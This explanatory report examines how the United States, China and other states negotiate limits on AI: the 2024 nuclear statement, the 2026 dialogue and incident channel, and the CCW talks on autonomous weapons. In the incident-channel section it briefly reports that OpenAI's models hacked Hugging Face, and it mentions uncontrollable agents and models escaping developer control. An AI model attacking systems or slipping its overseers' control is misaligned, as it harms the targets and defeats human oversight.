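# Negotiating limits on AI behaviour and deployment between rival states

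## What kinds of limits can rival states place on AI?

Governments that distrust one another have negotiated limits on weapons for more than 150 years. European powers signed an agreement on exploding bullets in 1868, the leading naval powers limited their battle fleets in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over nuclear missiles for much of the Cold War. Rival states are now negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) too. They could try to limit what AI systems do, how armies and agencies use them, or how powerful they become. General theories of bargaining suggest that rules on behaviour should be easier to agree than rules on power or territory, but this is inferred from other disputes and may not hold for AI.

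The United States and China matter most, since their companies build nearly all of the strongest AI systems. Russia is well behind in AI, but it is one of the three largest nuclear powers and is fighting a war in Ukraine, so a rule about AI in weapons would have a large gap without it. Companies would not sign an agreement between states, but they would have to do much of the work of complying with it. For example, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and Chinese governments can warn each other about serious AI incidents, each needs domestic rules requiring its companies to report them.

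In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November they also agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government has explained how the November understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents are to meet in December for the fourth time this year (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026).

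### Conduct, capability and territory

A *conduct limit* is a rule on what an AI system may do, or on how a state may use or deploy it. For example, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, in the wording of TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The agreement left both countries free to build the most powerful AI they could, and to use it almost anywhere else in their armed forces.

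Some older arms control rules also limit conduct rather than capabilities. A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the ban sets no limit on a laser's power. It is based on the weapon's purpose, so the negotiators didn't have to guess how laser technology would develop. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) propose a programme of rules on conduct for the United States and China. They define behavioral arms control as informal initiatives that reduce military risk by focusing on actions rather than capabilities, and their examples include military exercises and deployments in certain areas. Conduct limits can also be set by treaty, as the laser ban was.

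A *capability limit* is a rule on how powerful AI systems may be, or on the chips and computation used to build them. The familiar precedent is nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, expired in February 2026. It capped the number of warheads and missiles each side could deploy but had no rule on when either side could fire them.

Washington and Beijing have no agreed limit of this kind on AI, but the United States imposes one on China by restricting exports of advanced chips. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 the best AI chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Beijing was suspicious of capability limits before then. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that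 Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap.

A *territorial settlement* divides land or control over a place. At Yalta in 1945, the Soviet, American and British leaders agreed on Poland's eastern border and on zones of occupation in Germany. When Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, critics compared the meeting to Yalta, and Putin answered that Yalta had only "codified the existing reality", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Dividing land would do little to settle a dispute about AI, but territorial settlements matter here as a standard of comparison because rival states have so often fought over territory.

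Some rules fit under more than one heading. Suppose two governments forbid using models above a given capability level to do AI research. This is a conduct limit, because the models may still exist and do medical or office work. It is also a capability limit, because it applies only to models above a capability threshold and because slower research would make future models weaker. A government that feared falling behind would probably treat the ban as a cap on its power, whatever the agreement was called.

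Negotiators sometimes restrict something they can observe because they cannot observe what worries them. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of small armed drones that hunt people in swarms. The concern is the software, but an outsider cannot easily tell which drones have it, so states might do better to ban all small armed drones. Several Cold War treaties prohibited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. A rule can also limit conduct in a particular place, as the ban on military bases in Antarctica does without settling who owns the territory.

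*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some keep states from getting the underlying technology, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does. Others allow the technology but ban developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, as with land mines. Some allow the weapon but limit its quantity, and others regulate only its use in war. All but the last type restrict what a state possesses, so they are closer to capability limits.

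### How developers train, deploy and update a model

Most of the AI systems at issue are *models*. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or computer code through the program, which repeatedly predicts something, such as the next word in a sentence. The training software compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions tend to be better. Later training trains the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out longer tasks.

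All this takes a great deal of *compute*, which means the number of calculations that go into training or running a model, or the chips that perform them. Lamberth and Scharre describe leading models that needed thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and report that the compute behind such models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. Running a finished model, called *inference*, takes far less compute per task. Proposals to control AI through hardware therefore tend to focus on training. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and a large training run needs a great many of them. The difference shrinks when a developer runs thousands of copies of a model at once as *agents*, which carry out many-step tasks on computers with little supervision, because that many copies also need large data centres.

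*Deployment* means putting a trained model to use. The public may use it through an app, the developer's staff may use it to write code or do research, or an armed force may build it into planning software or drones. An agreement that covered only public release would leave companies free to use stronger models internally and governments free to use them in secret.

Changing a model costs much less than building one. *Fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training, adapts a model to a new job without repeating the costly first stage. Developers can also swap in newer weights, or change the software and instructions around the model, without altering the machine it runs on. Copying a model is easier still, because its weights are a computer file. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but it leaked onto the message board 4chan. Lamberth and Scharre observe that this complicates arms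 control, because a state could update its software after inspectors had left, far faster than it could build another missile.

The same model can serve a hospital and an army because most of what it learns in training is general. A model that reads computer code well will find a weakness in a program whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. People in arms control call such technology *dual-use*. The best-known case is Mythos, a model from Anthropic, a private American company that does not make arms. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Mythos appeared in 2026, officials and people in the industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, and that alarm in both capitals helped to revive the idea of an emergency channel. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI with electricity, and a ban on all military AI with a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". They think limits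 on particular military uses have better prospects.

### The forms an agreement can take

The loosest kind of limit is a *joint statement*, in which governments publish what they agree on. In Shenzhen, for example, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it. Putin later acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, The Korea Times reported.

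In a *political commitment*, a government promises to do or refrain from something specific without making the promise legally binding. It may do so alone or in a joint statement. In 2023 the United States put forward a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of that year, according to Kühn and Williams. Such promises can involve substantial action. At the end of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty.

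A *confidence-building measure* is a practical step that makes a rival's behaviour easier to understand, or makes an accident less likely to lead to fighting. It need not limit anything. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries have also been working on a memorandum on accident prevention, though The Korea Times described progress as slow. The planned channel for AI incidents is one such measure. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the AI dialogue itself could serve as another.

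A *binding treaty* creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Kühn and Williams argue that partisanship in Congress has made it much harder for American presidents to conclude and keep formal agreements. This is one reason they prefer informal agreements.

Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has made little difference to whether states keep an agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporters, has had some success in limiting the spread of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. A written text still helps, mainly by making clear what each side expects of the other.

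### What a rule needs in order to work

No court or police force can compel a great power to keep its word, so a rule between rivals depends on their own interests. Each must prefer both sides obeying the rule to neither obeying it. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty wanted to avoid a costly race in warships, and CNAS considers that shared wish a main reason for the agreement. States are less willing to restrain themselves when a weapon is very useful. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, and CNAS attributes the difference to military value.

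Each side also needs *verification*, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit sites, while under the first US-Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles, each government relied on its own intelligence. Verification is hard for AI. Lamberth and Scharre judge that a rival would probably be unable to observe restrictions on the role of AI in nuclear command and control, which Biden and Xi agreed to restrict in 2024. Vague or narrow wording makes verification harder, because the parties must first agree on what a breach is. For example, before the First World War states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, and Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters.

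Finally, a state that considers cheating has to expect a response. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states more than law does. With AI, the threat of such retaliation may not always be credible. A government that discovers its rival has handed launch decisions to software gains nothing obvious by doing the same, and would have to find another way to punish its rival.

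## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have made only a few commitments about AI, none of them in a treaty. The commitment on military decisions that Bessent reported in November 2026 does not appear in any written statement. The two governments have also often described the results of their meetings differently.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

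The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks ended without a joint statement, a shared project or new rules. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on chips.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further that November, when they met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that both sides agreed on "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". China had resisted making such a public declaration until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The commitment required little change from the United States, because a Biden administration memorandum issued a month earlier had prohibited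 the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

The White House's sentence applies only to the decision to use the weapons, not to software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends targets. A president could personally make the final decision, as promised, while relying on an AI system's mistaken warning that missiles were on their way.

### The May 2026 summit in Beijing

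After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, and Geopolitechs describes chip export controls as the main subject of negotiation. This began to change when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but at first only the Chinese government formally announced a new dialogue.

On 17 May, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to China. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises it at length, covering Boeing aircraft, farm exports, rare earths and Iran, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter who asked about AI that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

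Trump and Bessent confirmed this more loosely in television interviews quoted by Geopolitechs. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but said it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society named this protocol as one of two developments to watch before Xi's return visit in September. She thought China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But in September, Bessent was still talking about starting to discuss protocols.

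### The two texts of September 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. China's Ministry of Commerce, in a statement covered by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says the two sides held the first session of the dialogue during these talks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* instead describes the November session as the first.

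Trump played down the subject in public. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that AI development should always be "under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these public remarks with the negotiations already under way.

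Both governments then published texts within about a day of each other. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit late on 25 September, Washington time, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

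| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement mentioned |

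The texts match on every practical point. Their dates differ but probably mean the same thing, since the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the next session would take place before the end of November.

The disagreement is about what to call AI. The Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general since September, and the White House says Xi agreed to adopt it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. It said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

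Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, a definition that would exclude nearly every incident so far. The ambiguity makes no practical difference yet, but it could matter in a binding agreement. Negotiators drafting a duty to report "SI incidents" would have to settle which meaning they intended.

The Chinese text also records, separately from the eight items, that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but this agreement does not mention AI.

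### What the incident channel is for

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House gave no definition and that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

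In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open AI tools. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. He also listed uncontrollable agents among the dangers that the two governments might agree to treat as the most serious. Neither September text settles whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an attack, or how soon.

Chinese negotiators seem to want a more demanding arrangement. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November based on conversations with people involved in the talks on the Chinese side. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information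 to share. The post also called for constraints to deal with a failure to report. If the United States accepted all this, the channel would oblige both governments to disclose such incidents.

American officials have been wary of anything so formal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported that Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals.

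### Shenzhen and the agreement nobody wrote down

Bessent was more positive before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, targeting Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres abroad because they cannot buy the hardware. The United States was therefore tightening limits on China's AI capabilities while discussing how AI should be tested and controlled.

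Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The account does not attribute the same view to Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed on minimum guardrails but gives no details. According to VOA, Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

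Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account after the trip. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision by SI, and had ruled out autonomy "for major military actions". The quotations are in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

These are two different rules. Requiring a human role in *any* military decision by AI would cover an air-defence system that has only seconds to fire at an incoming missile, while a ban on autonomy in *major* actions probably would not. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who sees a machine's recommendation but has no power to stop it is arguably involved. As Udinmwen notes, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Checking each other's compliance is a harder problem.

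Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he should know what the two presidents discussed. But he was on television summarising a private conversation, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account is compatible with his but far more general. Keeping AI under human control could mean keeping people in charge of weapons or preventing AI systems from escaping their developers' control. For now, the agreement is best treated as an oral understanding reported by one side.

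### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the United States and China held the AI talks reported for 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said on 21 November that both governments had confirmed the session, but it named no official as the source for the date. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention the meeting. The talks may have happened quietly, or the governments may have postponed them.

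It seems less likely that the Shenzhen summit replaced the session. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, and he expected the summit to advance the dialogue. But UDN still described the session as a future event two days after the presidents met.

The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel has opened. They could still pass on a warning through ordinary diplomatic contacts, as they could before September.

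### What the agreements require

Some of these items are conduct limits. Others are procedures, which commit governments to meet, talk or notify each other. The rest are statements of principle, which describe how things should be without requiring any particular action.

| Item | Who reported it | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | The White House, as a shared position | Conduct limit | Keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
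| AI dialogue (announced May 2026, set up in September) | China in May; both governments in September | Procedure | Meet and exchange views, with a session due by the end of November |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Procedure | Set up the channel |
| AI under human control (September and November 2026) | Xi, in his own remarks | Statement of principle | Nothing specific |
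| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | Conduct limit, unwritten | Keep a person involved, in ways still to be defined |

The agreement on the term "super intelligence" does not fit any of these groups, and it has not changed what the Chinese government calls the technology.

The written commitments that both governments made in September require very little of them. The agreement contains no duty to report, so neither government would break it by telling nobody that a company in its country had lost control of a model. Failing to hold the November session would be a clearer breach, though a minor one.

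The only limits the two countries have agreed on AI conduct concern military decisions. No agreed rule covers cyberattacks by AI agents, the use of AI to develop biological weapons, or what a company must do before it releases a model. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss developers' obligations before release. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would be a step in that direction, but a much easier one than accepting a duty to test their own models.

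Who runs the talks may also matter. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The new dialogue is part of the trade negotiations led by Bessent and He. This gives it senior leadership and a regular schedule, but neither official commands armed forces, so other people would have to work out any rule on military AI. Because the dialogue is tied to trade, a new tariff fight could easily interrupt it, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

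## Why is there no binding treaty on autonomous weapons?

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Governments have been discussing limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than they have discussed any other limit on AI conduct. There is still no treaty, mainly because the talks run by consensus and the United States and Russia do not want binding rules. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments in Geneva agreed to work on a text for two more years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

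### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It is meant to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but may turn down the others.

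The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Russia can therefore stop the other 127 parties from adopting a protocol on autonomous weapons, even though it would be free to stay out of the protocol itself.

The parties must also agree on procedure by consensus. When they opened their five-yearly review conference on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the session had to adjourn.

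The parties last banned a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers; a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Defenders of the rule usually argue that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, wrote in a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that talks elsewhere would probably produce agreements that none of the key states joined, because those states would lose their veto.

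### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW parties gave most of the work to a group of governmental experts. In 2023 they told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant drafting the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty.

The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result". Several other delegates regretted how much had been dropped during the negotiations. The table draws on their statements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic, unofficial transcript.

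| Subject | Agreed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A working description of lethal autonomous weapons | |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with the law of war | Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Technical standards | Users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects; measures against bias | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
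| Prohibitions | Existing law applies | Bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people |
| Legal review | | A new review after a system is modified |
| Responsibility | Accountability cannot pass to a machine | Detail on how to apply this in practice |

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name the delegations, but campaigners blamed the United States and Russia, which both had reasons to prefer the shorter text.

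The wording on human control also changed. In 2025 delegates debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, delegates from several countries described the agreed concept as "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" describes only the judgment. Italy added that people could exercise it "directly or indirectly", which might cover an engineer who set a weapon's limits months before it was fired. But France understood the text to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems.

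The agreed text is also weak because it treats human control as a way of complying with the law of war. A government could therefore argue that a machine needs less human control if it follows the law more reliably than soldiers do. Russia already sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons as a way to reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Even a government that accepted a stricter rule would have trouble proving its compliance.

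### Which weapons would a treaty cover?

Experts took more than a decade to agree on a description of autonomous weapons. The American delegation said this was partly because it was hard to avoid covering too much or too little. A broad definition would include systems that few governments would give up, such as the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

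A very narrow definition would leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted. China said at the talks in 2018 that the weapons of concern were those that nobody could stop after launch and that could also teach themselves to exceed their makers' expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it while developing almost any other autonomous weapon.

The description the experts adopted in September came with an interpretive statement by the chair, and Colombia and Ireland both said future work should build on it. The parties may therefore have accepted the same words without agreeing on exactly what they cover.

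The dispute extends even to basic facts about the war in Ukraine. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says that Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones there to deadly effect. IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Part of the disagreement is over what "fully" means. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes that public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular strike.

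### Is the existing law of war enough?

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. An army that uses one must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for adding to these rules. The United States was less dismissive and wanted the experts to spell out how the existing rules apply and governments to tell each other how they follow them. In October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

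The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thinks general rules are not reliable enough. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also wants to restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it is carrying troops but might be struck after it has gone back to carrying passengers.

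These two rules would go beyond existing law, and governments can reasonably disagree about them. Under the ICRC's proposal, a weapon designed to destroy tanks could not attack infantry, even in a desert with no civilians for miles, so some attacks that are lawful now would become illegal.

The experts' decision to drop a third rule is harder to explain. The rule would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC and Brazil regard this prohibition as part of existing law. If opponents of a treaty are right that existing law is sufficient, they should have had little objection to restating it. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on how the existing rules apply. That may be true, but if governments cannot agree on what the law already forbids, their disagreement is a weak reason to rely on that law alone.

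### Who wants a treaty?

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution cannot oblige states to negotiate, and many of its supporters have no prospect of building these weapons soon.

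American opposition is fairly recent. When the committee held a similar vote in 2023, India and Russia were among the five opponents but the United States was not, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. But that resolution mainly requested a report on governments' views, so it was easier to accept.

The 163 votes also overstate support for a binding treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of one. A little over 95 expressed support at the November conference, where Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort by proposing that negotiations begin.

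Reports conflict on whether France and Germany support a binding treaty. IBTimes UK puts both among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever could win consensus, so its position was probably somewhere in between.

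China's position is deliberately ambiguous. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, quotes it as favouring a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Antena 3 reports that at the November conference China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. Beijing could do this without risk of being bound, since it could count on Moscow and Washington to object. It might well accept a treaty that defined autonomous weapons narrowly, but its willingness has not been tested.

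Israel opposes binding rules and has tried to keep the September text from becoming a step towards them. It told the other parties that the text's elements did not prejudge the form of any agreement. Like Russia and the United States, it wants to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in the CCW.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The November conference began with majority support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the closed-door drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, the proposed protocol first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". The drafters then removed the presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday, they were considering a mandate to "negotiate,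 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible for the result, but diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Russia seems to have been the last to hold out, but its agreement would not have produced a binding mandate, because the United States did not want one either.

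The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". But the parties will again decide by consensus, so any government that opposes binding rules can block them in 2028.

The talks have advanced slowly, with each mandate slightly closer to an agreement but none requiring the result to be binding. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and they now ask for an instrument.

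According to Antena 3, the American delegation also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. This lends some support to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting. It also suggests that the US government is more comfortable discussing a human role privately with China than accepting a written rule with 127 other parties.

### The voluntary alternatives

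Outside the CCW, governments have meanwhile made promises about military AI. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 asks states to put senior officials in charge of high-risk military uses of AI, test their systems and be able to shut down any that behave in unintended ways. Most states that joined that year were American allies or partners, and China and Russia did not join.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a general call to action. Russia was not invited. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined.

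The summits have been losing the states that matter most, even though their texts are not binding. The decline probably has several causes. The later texts were more specific than the first, and the American government that took office in 2025 has been hostile to international rules on AI generally.

The same reluctance appeared in a General Assembly vote on nuclear weapons in December 2025. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution went well beyond the 2024 US-China statement because it also covered the systems behind a decision to use the weapons.

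Cleobury suggested that the five permanent members of the Security Council could each promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and that the Council could then endorse the promises in a resolution. The resolution would give them some legal weight without a treaty. After the 2025 vote, it looks unlikely that all five would agree to this.

### Could the other states go ahead alone?

In 2007 a group of governments frustrated with the CCW began separate talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave unexploded ones behind. They committed themselves to a ban before negotiations started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The talks produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states have joined, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues.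 The paper proposes the same approach for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum, since it can also decide by vote.

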